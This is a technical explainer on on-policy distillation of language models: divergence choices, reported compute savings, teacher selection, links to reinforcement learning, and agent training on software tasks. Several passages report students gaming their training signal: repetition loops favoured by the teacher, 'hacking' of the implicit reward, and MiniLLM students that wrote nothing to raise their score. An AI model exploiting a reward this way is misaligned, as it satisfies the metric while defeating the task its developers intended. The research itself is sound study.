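Comparing full distributions doesn't fix this if the divergence is reverse KL. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that reverse KL pushes each logit in proportion to the student's current probability for that token, while forward KL pushes it by the teacher's probability minus the student's. Suppose the student in the table gave "restore" a probability of 0.001 and "rewrite" 0.899. Forward KL would push the logit for "restore" up by 0.80, and reverse KL would push it up by about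 0.009, roughly 90 times less.

Strauss and colleagues tested this on programming interfaces published after the student's release, so the student initially gave the correct names very little probability. With forward KL, or an equal mix of the two divergences, the student soon named the correct interface as often as its teacher. It learned much more slowly with reverse KL over the full vocabulary. They also proved that the number of updates needed grows as a power of one over the starting probability under reverse KL, but only with its logarithm under forward KL. The experiment is stronger evidence than the proof, which guarantees an exponent of only about 0.08 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. When the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, especially when the teacher was far more capable.

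### The reported savings

Thinking Machines was inspired by a comparison from the development of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, started with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on its teachers' outputs. They then continued training it in two different ways from the same checkpoint, using only math and coding problems. The main benchmark was AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

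| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | Not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation came out ahead on all six benchmarks with a tenth of the GPU hours. Both GPU-hour counts start at the shared checkpoint, and nothing in the report suggests that the 1,800 hours for distillation include training the teachers. Those teachers are the largest dense and the largest mixture-of-experts models in Qwen3, and each had gone through four stages of training, two of them reinforcement learning. The count is fair for a developer who already has the teachers and wants six smaller models from them, as Yang and colleagues did. A developer who had to build a teacher first would need GPU hours for its reinforcement learning as well as for distillation.

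Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, a gain of one problem in each year. Reinforcement learning changed neither figure. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure, the best of eight attempts, on students first fine-tuned on worked solutions. Sampled-token distillation from Qwen3-8B lowered this score for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter students and raised it for the 8-billion one, so the claim that distillation widens the range is at best unsettled.

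In its replication, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with responses from another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The company extrapolated from its fine-tuning run that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts. Compared with this estimate, distillation needed about 9 times less computation if the fine-tuning data already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher had to generate it. Nobody ran the 2-million-prompt baseline, and the trend might have flattened earlier, which would make the real reduction in computation larger.

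Thinking Machines presents the experiment with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and counts computation on that basis, but it discloses in a side note that it actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Yang and colleagues had distilled Qwen3-8B from larger models, so the student was two distillation steps removed from the models trained with reinforcement learning.

In a further experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into the original base model. The student reached its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning had used. It also matched that score when it trained on 5,120 attempts at a single math problem. The company attributes this to reinforcement learning using most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while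 distillation only has to teach the strategy already found.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83% without reducing the model's knowledge of the documents.

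### Which teachers work

A higher-scoring teacher is not always a better one. Li, Zuo and colleagues distilled from several teachers on math problems and found that two conditions had to be met.

One was that the student and teacher had "compatible thinking patterns". They measured this by overlap, the share of the student's 16 most likely tokens that are also among the teacher's 16. They tried two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. One teacher was a base model trained further with reinforcement learning, and the other was the finished Qwen3 release with its reasoning mode off. The student overlapped more with the first teacher at the start and learned more from it. The overlaps later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained.

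The teacher also needed abilities that the student lacked. A 1.5-billion-parameter student from the DeepSeek family gained little from the 7-billion model of the same series, which came from the same training process. It gained much more from a version of that 7-billion model given additional reinforcement learning. The same contrast appeared in the Qwen family. In these experiments, the new ability that made a teacher useful came from reinforcement learning.

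Li, Zuo and colleagues then reversed the process by taking a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and using its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. When they replaced this teacher with the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student's performance fell to the same level along nearly the same path. Distillation moves a student toward the teacher's token choices on text the student wrote, and the teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how well the student will perform afterwards.

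In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's likely tokens rose from about 72% to over 91%, and these few shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability. Training on the shared tokens alone gave nearly the full benefit, while training on the unshared ones gave much less. Reverse KL can hardly change the probability of a token that the student almost never writes, so the gains come from shifting probability among continuations that are already likely under both models.

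A student whose outputs initially differ too much from its teacher's can first train on the teacher's outputs. After distillation from the Qwen3 teacher had worked poorly for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200,000 of that teacher's responses. Distillation was then more stable and reached higher accuracy. Wording the prompts as in the teacher's training also helped. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs raises the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens, so the student samples them often enough to learn from them.

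Both groups found that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student learns little from a related 7-billion-parameter teacher, but they explain this differently. Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute it to a lack of new knowledge in the teacher. Zhang and colleagues point out that the student gave less probability to this teacher's most likely tokens than to those of a teacher it did learn from. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's outputs might raise those probabilities, but it wouldn't help if the teacher has no new knowledge to pass on.

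The failing teacher also tended to score correct responses higher than incorrect ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues averaged the scores over each response. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect response, the correct one had the higher average about 75% of the time with the failing teacher and 73% with the successful one. The researchers suspect that the failing teacher's token scores change the parameters in conflicting directions, so the changes largely cancel out, but they have not tested this.

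### How the sampled-token score goes wrong

Scores for single tokens can be wrong for trivial reasons. Models mark the end of a response with a special token, which varies between models. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the student and teacher used different end markers. Training suppressed the student's marker, and the student produced the teacher's marker too rarely to learn it. The student gradually lost the ability to stop, and its responses grew longer and more repetitive until they hit the length limit. Giving both models the same marker, or ignoring the score at the end marker's position, fixed the problem.

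Such a token also disturbs the rest of the training, because all positions share the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues updated on a single position, the sampled token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score. In ordinary training, with many positions in each update, it did so only about half the time. In one batch, a single end marker had a score of −22.5, making it about six billion times less probable under the teacher than under the student. Among the 200 positions they examined, this marker accounted for almost a third of the influence that positions had on one another.

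Similar trouble arises when the teacher and student divide text into tokens differently. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tag that opens a passage of reasoning. The student writes the tag as three tokens, but the teacher would split it elsewhere, so the student's first token gets a low score even though both models would write the same tag. Discarding the tokens that don't line up is safe but wastes some of the teacher's feedback. *SimCT* (2026) reports that many of the teacher's likely predictions fall outside the shared vocabulary, and that restoring the discarded feedback improves the student.

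Repetition is harder to fix because the teacher's probabilities favor it too. Once a student has repeated a paragraph, the most likely continuation under almost any language model is another repetition. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while its teacher still gives the repeated tokens high probability. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) calls this "student-induced teacher hacking". Zhang and colleagues confirmed it by having the teacher continue the student's text. The teacher rarely looped when it started from the original prompt, but looped much more often when it continued from a point near or after the start of a repetition. During the end-marker failure, the two models' agreement stayed high while the output deteriorated, so a developer who monitored only the divergence would have seen nothing wrong. Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable" is therefore open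 to doubt.

Even a sensible teacher disagrees with its student about things that do not matter, such as whether to write "four" or "4". Armandpour and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's guidance is useful. At points where a student's attempts branched, they ran many more attempts from each branch to estimate the chance of a correct answer. They used these estimates to compute the update that would most increase the student's success rate, then compared its direction with that of the distillation update, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on reading-comprehension questions, the average was 0.058 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on those that ended in a right one. The teacher's guidance helps mainly when the student is going wrong, and even then most of it has little to do with success. No single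 choice of teacher worked best across students and tasks.

Some proposed fixes use more of the teacher's distribution. Fu and colleagues compare the student and teacher on the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of only on the sampled token. This raised a student's average on five math benchmarks from 36.4 to 41.7, while the teacher scored 56.0. Using sampled tokens but ignoring the problematic special tokens gave 40.7. These differences are less reliable than they look, because the average gives the two AIME tests the same weight as much larger benchmarks, and nearly all of the rise to 41.7 comes from solving seven more AIME problems out of 60.

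Zhang and colleagues keep the sampled-token score at most positions and switch to forward KL where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's favored tokens. Compared with sampled-token distillation, this mixture raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in math and by about 3 in coding, and each training step took 2.5% to 6.8% longer. Using forward KL at every position did not do better than the mixture.

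However, Li, Zuo and colleagues found that sampled-token scores worked about as well as comparing 4, 16 or 64 tokens. This is probably because their teacher was a version of the student with extra reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that this same student already gave most of its probability to that teacher's most probable tokens. Sampled-token scores take less compute and may be enough when the models are this closely related, but they are riskier with an unrelated teacher.

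Length is a problem even for this well-matched pair. Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results when they limited responses to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and at the 15,000 limit the instability started at the end of the responses and spread toward the beginning. They also let the teacher take over from the student partway through long responses. The teacher's continuation raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but by only 2 points after 16,000. These experiments used single responses to math problems, with no environment to add further unpredictability. For longer tasks, the researchers suggest using teacher scores on short segments and an outcome reward for the whole.

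## Is on-policy distillation mathematically a form of reinforcement learning?

Thinking Machines ran its distillation experiments with its existing reinforcement learning script, which passed the teacher's scores to the loss function that normally takes rewards. The shared code suggests that the two methods are closely related, but it doesn't prove that they optimize the same objective.

Training a student to match a teacher over whole responses by minimizing reverse KL is a reinforcement learning problem in a standard sense, with a reward built from the teacher's probabilities. But most developers use a simplified version that doesn't credit a token for its later effects, and that version can equally well be derived as supervised learning.

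### One update, two derivations

The usual reinforcement learning methods for language models are *policy-gradient* methods. The student samples its actions, and the trainer changes the student's parameters by the sum, over all steps, of

advantage × ∇ log p(action | state)

Here p is the probability the student gives the action, and ∇ log p is the change in parameters that most increases log p. The *advantage* measures how much better the action was than a baseline. When the reward is the task's outcome, the advantage is often the run's reward minus the average reward of a group of runs. In sampled-token distillation, the advantage is the teacher score, log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for the same action. Sampled-token distillation therefore fits this description of a policy-gradient method.

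*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) obtains the same update without mentioning rewards. It holds one state fixed and treats the reverse KL in that state as an ordinary loss:

Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all tokens v

Changing the student's parameters changes both the weights p(v) and the log-ratios. The changes in the log-ratios average to zero because the student's probabilities always sum to 1. The gradient is therefore the average of log-ratio × ∇ log p over all tokens, weighted by p(v), and a single token sampled from the student gives an unbiased estimate of it. Training reduces the loss by stepping against this gradient, which flips the sign of the log-ratio and turns it into the teacher score.

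On-policy distillation can be implemented without a policy-gradient term. In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the trainer computes half the square of the sampled token's log-ratio and differentiates it like any other loss. The derivative of ½x² is x times the derivative of x, so the gradient is again log-ratio × ∇ log p. For a token freshly sampled from the current student, this update is the same as that of a program with an explicit advantage term.

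### A reward built from two models

The argument so far concerns one token in one state. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, made the connection for whole responses. Reinforcement learning on language models often maximizes

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ ref)

where ref is a reference model, usually the student before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. To put distillation in this form, take the log-ratio for a whole response, then add and subtract log ref:

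log p − log q = (log p − log ref) − (log q − log ref)

Averaging both sides over the student's own responses gives

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ ref) − Eₚ[log q − log ref]

where Eₚ is the average over those responses. Minimizing the left side therefore means maximizing the average of log q − log ref, minus a KL penalty with β = 1. This quantity, log q − log ref, is the *implicit reward*. It is high for responses that the teacher is much more likely to write than the reference is.

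In the earlier example, the billing agent chooses among "rewrite", "restore" and "rerun". The reference is the untrained student, which gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the implicit rewards are −1.79, +0.98 and 0. If the student has reached 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 partway through training, its average reward is 0.05 and its KL from the reference is 0.21. Subtracting the reward from the KL gives 0.16, which is the student's reverse KL from the teacher.

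If a developer trained the teacher from the reference by KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and the training reached its optimum, then the teacher is proportional to ref × exp(reward/β). The implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of teacher to reference, then recovers the original reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. However, Yang, Liu and colleagues point out that the identity doesn't require the teacher to have been trained this way. The teacher and the reference can be unrelated models of different sizes. The log-ratio still works as a reward in the formula, but it need not correspond to any task.

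### Going past the teacher

Ordinary distillation weights the implicit reward and the KL penalty equally. Generalized on-policy distillation (G-OPD), the method that Yang, Liu and colleagues propose, multiplies the reward by a factor λ, which has nothing to do with the student data fraction in GKD. The best possible policy is then proportional to

q^λ × ref^(1 − λ)

At λ = 0 this is the reference and at λ = 1 it is the teacher. Values in between give a blend. Above 1, the target continues in the direction from the reference to the teacher and goes past the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues call this last case ExOPD. For λ = 2, the formula becomes the teacher's probability squared, divided by the reference's:

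| Token | Reference | Teacher | Teacher² ÷ reference | Target at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewrite | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| restore | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.133 | 0.95 |
| rerun | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2.250 | 1 |

The teacher raised the probability of "restore" from 0.3 to 0.8, and the target raises it further to 0.95. The probabilities must sum to 1, so "rerun" falls to 0.04 even though the teacher and reference assign it the same probability.

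Yang, Liu and colleagues tried this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off. They trained one teacher from it by reinforcement learning on 57,000 math problems and another on 25,000 coding problems, then distilled each teacher back into the original model. As λ rose from 0 to 1, accuracy and response length increased steadily toward the teacher's. Results were best at 1.25 and got worse at 1.5, where training could become unstable.

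| Model | Average on four math tests | Average on three coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| ExOPD, one student taught by both teachers | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the math teacher's score only to 46.9, so ExOPD's lead is not simply due to the teacher's training ending too early. The lead is small, though, and Yang, Liu and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 by its scores on these same tests, which slightly favors the single-teacher results. They kept that value for the later experiments. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7 in math, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.3 under ExOPD, compared with 42.6 under ordinary distillation. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.4,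 compared with 23.1. Both students stayed well below the teacher.

The instability appears if we add a fourth word to the example, with a probability of 0.00001 under the reference and 0.001 under the teacher. Neither model would normally write this word, but the teacher makes it a hundred times more likely than the reference does. The target gives it a probability of about 0.3% at λ = 1.25 and about 4% at λ = 2. If the ratio between two such small probabilities is mostly noise, the student learns to write the word for no good reason. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe this as the student "hacking" the implicit reward.

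Other researchers have had less success with extrapolation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, compared methods on four pairs of a base model and a teacher trained from it by reinforcement learning, one of them based on Qwen3-4B. Extrapolating the output probabilities left the student below its teacher in all four. They attribute part of the shortfall to sampling noise, which grows with (λ − 1)² and generally remains even when the student matches the teacher. Their own method, which extrapolates the model's internal activations, came close to the teacher or exceeded it on every pair. A student can therefore surpass its teacher, but increasing λ alone is not a reliable way to achieve this.

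*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) addresses the problem of tiny probabilities directly. A fixed λ moves the target different distances from the teacher in different states, depending on how much the two models disagree. D²-OPD caps the target's KL distance from the teacher in every state. It also chooses the direction of the move by combining the teacher's change from its own base model with the teacher's difference from the initial student. On three math competitions, a 4-billion-parameter base model distilled from Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2, compared with 27.6 for ordinary distillation and 37.7 for the best rival method.

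The implicit reward can also be used to train a different student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a small model before and after reinforcement learning and used the log-ratio between the two versions as the reward for a stronger student. The KL penalty kept this student close to its own starting point rather than to the small model's. Suppose the reference and teacher in the example are the two versions of the small model, and the stronger student begins with probabilities of 0.2 for "rewrite", 0.2 for "restore" and 0.6 for "rerun". With the reward and penalty weighted equally, its target probabilities are about 0.03, 0.46 and 0.51. The target reflects the small model's shift from "rewrite" to "restore" but keeps "rerun" near the student's original 0.6, whereas ordinary distillation would lower it to the teacher's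 0.1.

The difference matters when the student is better than its teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student that started at 56.7% on AIME 2024 fell to about 50% when it imitated a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%. The student rose to 63.1% when the reward was the teacher's before-and-after ratio. Feng and colleagues also found that a higher average implicit reward did not reliably bring higher accuracy, because the student could drift into text where both versions of the small model were unreliable.

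### What the common version leaves out

The KL identity concerns whole responses. Under the full objective, the advantage of a token is the sum of the teacher scores from that token to the end of the response. Earlier scores drop out of the average because a token cannot affect what came before it. Fu and colleagues write a family of updates with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

advantage at step t = scoreₜ + γ × scoreₜ₊₁ + γ² × scoreₜ₊₂ + …

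At γ = 1, this is the whole-response objective. The common sampled-token method uses γ = 0, which keeps only the token's own score. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore classifies its updates as biased approximations to the whole-response objective.

GKD leaves out the same effect because the trainer treats the student's text as fixed when computing the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as not backpropagating through the student's sampling. Each update is then a set of supervised problems, one for each state in the response, with no term that trains the student to reach or avoid particular states.

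Suppose the billing agent can fix the rounding by editing one line or by replacing the whole file, and that both student and teacher choose each option half the time. The teacher score for either choice is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The small student edits the line well, but when it replaces the file it tends to drop lines the teacher would have kept, so its later scores add up to −2 on average. At γ = 0, the choice to replace the file isn't penalized, and the student can only learn to copy the file more accurately. At γ = 1, the choice receives a penalty of −2. If the student never learns to copy better, the optimum under the whole-response objective is to replace the file about 12% of the time, though the teacher does so half the time.

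If the student could match the teacher in every state, both versions would have the same solution, because every gap between student and teacher would be zero. When the student is too limited to do this, assigning credit across time changes the final policy. Song and Zheng report a counterexample of this kind by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the local update gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later.

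Developers have a practical reason to leave out the later scores, because each one adds noise that is mostly unrelated to the token being updated. Fu and colleagues prove that, with bounded scores and gradients, the worst-case variance of the update grows at most as T² at γ = 0 and as T⁴ at γ = 1, where T is the length of the response. In a small simulated task, higher values of γ generally gave noisier gradients, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted without consistently approaching its target.

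Thinking Machines saw no benefit from counting later scores, but Song and Zheng report that γOPD, a method by Liu and colleagues, worked better with an intermediate discount than with either extreme. With no discounting, the gradients became very large and the student's output quickly lost its variety. *GR-OPD* (2026) gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on a weighted average of all the teacher scores and on how that average compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. This closely resembles outcome-reward training, with the average teacher score replacing the reward for success. But at the default discount of 0.99, the first 300 tokens carry about 95% of the weight in a long response.

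### MiniLLM

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of distillation with credit across time, and one of the earliest for language models. It uses the policy gradient theorem to derive the gradient of the reverse KL between whole responses. A token's advantage includes the teacher's scores for all later tokens, so the student learns to avoid words that would lead to text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

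MiniLLM then splits the gradient in two. One part measures the student's gap from the teacher at the current token, summed exactly over the whole vocabulary. The other multiplies ∇ log p for the sampled token by the total of the later teacher scores. The dispute about whether distillation is reinforcement learning can be traced to this second part, without which MiniLLM's gradient would be GKD's with reverse KL.

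Assigning credit across time brought problems familiar from reinforcement learning. Small students found repetitive sentences that earned high teacher scores, which Gu and colleagues call reward hacking. Because scores tend to be negative, a student could also improve its total by stopping early, and some learned to write nothing. To reduce these problems, Gu and colleagues sample each token from a mixture that gives the teacher's distribution 20% of the weight, and they divide the sum of later scores by the remaining length. These changes make the method more practical, but it is no longer strictly on-policy. With students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions, MiniLLM outperformed the usual distillation methods on all five test sets.

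AggreVaTe also assigns credit across time, but it calculates the cost of each action as if the teacher will finish the run. It can therefore teach a weak student to take a short road between cliffs that only the teacher can follow safely. MiniLLM adds up scores on the student's own continuation, so it can teach the student to avoid that road. Those scores still come from the teacher's probabilities, however, and the distillation objective does not depend on whether the answer is right.

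### Instruction and evaluation

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd ed., 2018) distinguishes between two kinds of feedback. *Evaluative* feedback measures how good the chosen action was, but not whether a better one existed. *Instructive* feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, while reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, so the learner has to try different actions to find out which is best.

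In DAgger, the teacher's label for a kart near the edge of the track is the same whether the student steers left or right at that point. Similarly, GKD gives the student the teacher's full next-token distribution for each state, and the token the student wrote affects only later states.

Sampled-token distillation is evaluative in form, since the score for "rewrite" does not show which word the teacher gives a higher probability. This limitation comes from estimating the gradient from sampled tokens. A trainer with access to all the teacher's probabilities can compute the full reverse-KL gradient in a state without sampling any token there. The sampled-token version discards that instructive information to save computation and memory, and recovers it gradually through repeated sampling.

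An outcome reward is harder to convert into instruction. To learn whether restoring the line makes the tests pass, someone has to restore it and run them. In distillation, the teacher is already the best policy, and repeated attempts bring the student closer to it without discovering anything that the teacher lacks. ExOPD is a partial exception because no existing model matches its target, but the trainer can still use two fixed models to calculate its implicit reward for any response, without learning whether the response solves the task.

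A reward calculated this way can also conflict with success at the task. Song and Zheng cite a second counterexample by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the teacher earns a higher task reward than the student. An idealized step toward the teacher still lowers the student's task reward, even though it improves the student by the measure it is trained on.

### Does the identity prove too much?

An obvious objection to the KL identity is that anyone can rewrite a supervised loss as a reward. Take ordinary behavior cloning, where the demonstration contains "restore". The supervised update is ∇ log p(restore). Now let the student sample its own word instead, and give it a reward of 1/p(restore) if it picks "restore" and 0 otherwise. It picks that word with probability p(restore), so the average policy-gradient update is

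p(restore) × [1/p(restore)] × ∇ log p(restore) = ∇ log p(restore)

This is exactly the supervised update. If a reward formula were enough to make a method reinforcement learning, behavior cloning would qualify and the term would no longer be useful.

The objection is fair, but the KL identity is more specific than this trick. In a normal reinforcement learning problem, the reward doesn't change just because the policy did. In the cloning example, the reward falls from 3.3 to 1.25 as the student's probability of "restore" rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The implicit reward log q − log ref doesn't change with the student, because both models are fixed. The identity is also limited to reverse KL. GKD with forward KL cannot be written as a fixed reward for each response minus a KL penalty for drifting from a reference.

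A more damaging point is that the reference can be any model at all. If we choose the teacher as the reference, the implicit reward is zero for every response and the penalty does all the work. Yang, Liu and colleagues' own algebra makes this plain, since their objective can also be written as

(λ − 1) × average implicit reward − KL(p ‖ teacher)

At λ = 1 the reward disappears, so ordinary distillation can be described with or without a reward, and the student ends up the same either way. When λ differs from 1, the choice of reference changes the target, so ExOPD has a reward in a stronger sense. Direct-OPD does too, because its KL penalty is measured against the student's own starting point, and without the reward the student would have nothing to learn.

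Even when the objective contains a reward, the student can be trained with a supervised loss. D²-OPD solves a small KL-regularized problem in each state to get a target, then trains the student to imitate that target with forward KL, which is a supervised loss. Li, Chen and colleagues instead start from supervised learning. They fit the student's activations to a target by squared error, and show that this is equivalent to maximizing a reward with a quadratic penalty.

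Whether on-policy distillation counts as reinforcement learning therefore depends on the definition as well as the algebra. If reinforcement learning is defined broadly as maximizing a fixed reward over the policy's own behavior, MiniLLM's objective and the whole-response form of ExOPD qualify, and ordinary sampled-token distillation is a truncated approximation. Sampled-token distillation at γ = 0 does not qualify under a narrower definition that requires learning from the consequences of actions.

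Asking what each method uses is more informative than asking whether it is reinforcement learning, so the table below applies four tests. Sampled-token distillation passes two of them, and MiniLLM largely passes three. AggreVaTe passes all four, although it was introduced as imitation learning. GKD has the same results as DAgger, which fits GKD's origins. The entries describe the basic version of each method, without a separate outcome reward.

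| Method | Does the student's own behavior supply the states? | Is the feedback about the action taken? | Does an action get credit for later effects? | Does training use the task outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | No, the label is the teacher's action | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes, sometimes mixed with the teacher's | No, the label is the teacher's action | No | No |
| AggreVaTe | Yes, sometimes mixed with the teacher's | Yes | Yes, with the teacher finishing the run | Yes, as a cost |
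| GKD, fully on-policy | Yes | No, it compares full distributions | No | No |
| Sampled-token distillation, γ = 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MiniLLM | Mostly, with some teacher influence | Partly, through the later scores | Yes, through later teacher scores | No |
| Outcome-reward reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, usually one result for the whole run | Yes | Yes |

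## How well does it train agents that act over many turns?

Most of the distillation experiments so far used math problems, which a student answers in a single turn. On-policy distillation (OPD) and interactive imitation also work for agents that act over many turns, and they have turned some very weak small models into fairly competent agents. But plain OPD tends to become less useful as a run goes on, because the student gets into situations where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide.

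### Which tokens the teacher scores

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, write the probability of an agent's trajectory as two products:

Π p(token | state) × Π P(observation | history)

The first covers every token the student writes, and the second covers everything the environment returns. The student's parameters appear only in the first. The trainer therefore keeps the observations in the state, where they influence every later token, but leaves them out of the loss. With invented token counts, the billing agent's run looks like this:

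| Turn | The student writes | Tokens scored | The environment returns | Tokens read but not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command to open the file | 60 | Contents of the file | 2,000 |
| 2 | New rounding line, with the line above deleted | 180 | Confirmation of the edit | 50 |
| 3 | Command to run the tests | 30 | Undefined-name error | 400 |
| 4 | Diagnosis and restored line | 120 | Confirmation of the edit | 50 |
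| 5 | Command to run the tests and submit if they pass | 40 | Passing tests | 100 |

The teacher reads the whole run but scores only the student's 430 tokens. The deletion on turn 2 gets a low score if the teacher, having read the file, would have kept the line. If the teacher would have deleted it too, the later error message doesn't lower the score, because the common version of OPD doesn't credit or blame an action for what follows.

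The deletion also changes what the teacher evaluates afterwards. If the student had kept the line, the tests would have passed on turn 3 and the student could have submitted its work. Instead, the teacher evaluates the student's repair of a broken file.

In DAgger-style training, the student would learn the teacher's actions in these five states. The student's deletion would stay in the history but never be a training target.

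### Interactive imitation on software bugs

Li, Qiang and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. In each of five rounds they collected 512 trajectories, choosing at random whether the teacher or the student took each turn. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the rest. In a second variant, named after AggreVaTe, the student acted for up to 40 turns and the teacher finished the run. This variant trains on the teacher's actions and records no costs, so it borrows only the switch from student to teacher from AggreVaTe.

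The reinforcement learning baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on 684 successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |
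| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads OPD by about 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger, so the lead could shrink if the experiment were repeated. Its lead over SFT is partly due to more data, but it remained when Li, Qiang and colleagues matched the number of training samples. In that comparison, on a 100-task subset, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 26% with DAgger, while with SFT it peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

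The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the run used only 293 tasks and both students began with few successes to learn from.

Much of the improvement came from learning to submit a patch at all. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted one on only 52% of tasks, compared with about 98% after SFT, OPD or DAgger. About 22% of submitted patches solved the issue before training, compared with 24% after SFT or OPD and 28% after DAgger. The untrained model may have submitted mainly on easier tasks, so these percentages probably understate the improvement in its patches. Still, SFT and OPD seem to have increased how often the student submitted a patch more than they improved the patches themselves.

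Lauffer and colleagues had the student hand over to the expert at a random turn within the first 30. They kept a run only if the final patch passed the unit tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. Their larger student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's complete runs and solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

- Another 3,000 complete expert runs raised the score to 36.0%.
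- A mix of 961 complete runs and 961 runs with a handover raised it to 39.0%.
- With 2,000 complete runs and the same 961 handovers, it reached 40.0%.

Replacing some demonstrations with recoveries from the student's own errors therefore improved the student more than adding demonstrations did. The 7-billion-parameter student, taught by an open 32-billion-parameter model, showed a 14% relative gain over training on complete expert runs.

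Lauffer and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning. Their nearest comparison was fine-tuning the student on its own successful runs, which barely helped the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all the larger model's gain, leaving it at 31.8%. Runs that pass the tests can also include steps not worth copying. In some, the agent had read the same files over and over, and when these runs stayed in the data the larger model reached only 36.4%.

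Having the teacher finish every run is expensive and often unnecessary. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares full continuations with ones that stop after a few turns, whatever the outcome. A single turn may be too short to show a recovery, and the teacher has to read a long new history to produce it. After many turns, the states are mostly the teacher's own, and the student is less likely to reach them. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark with search, the benefit leveled off after two or three turns. On a set of command-line tasks, three-turn continuations beat the best result from complete demonstrations at 83% lower teacher cost.

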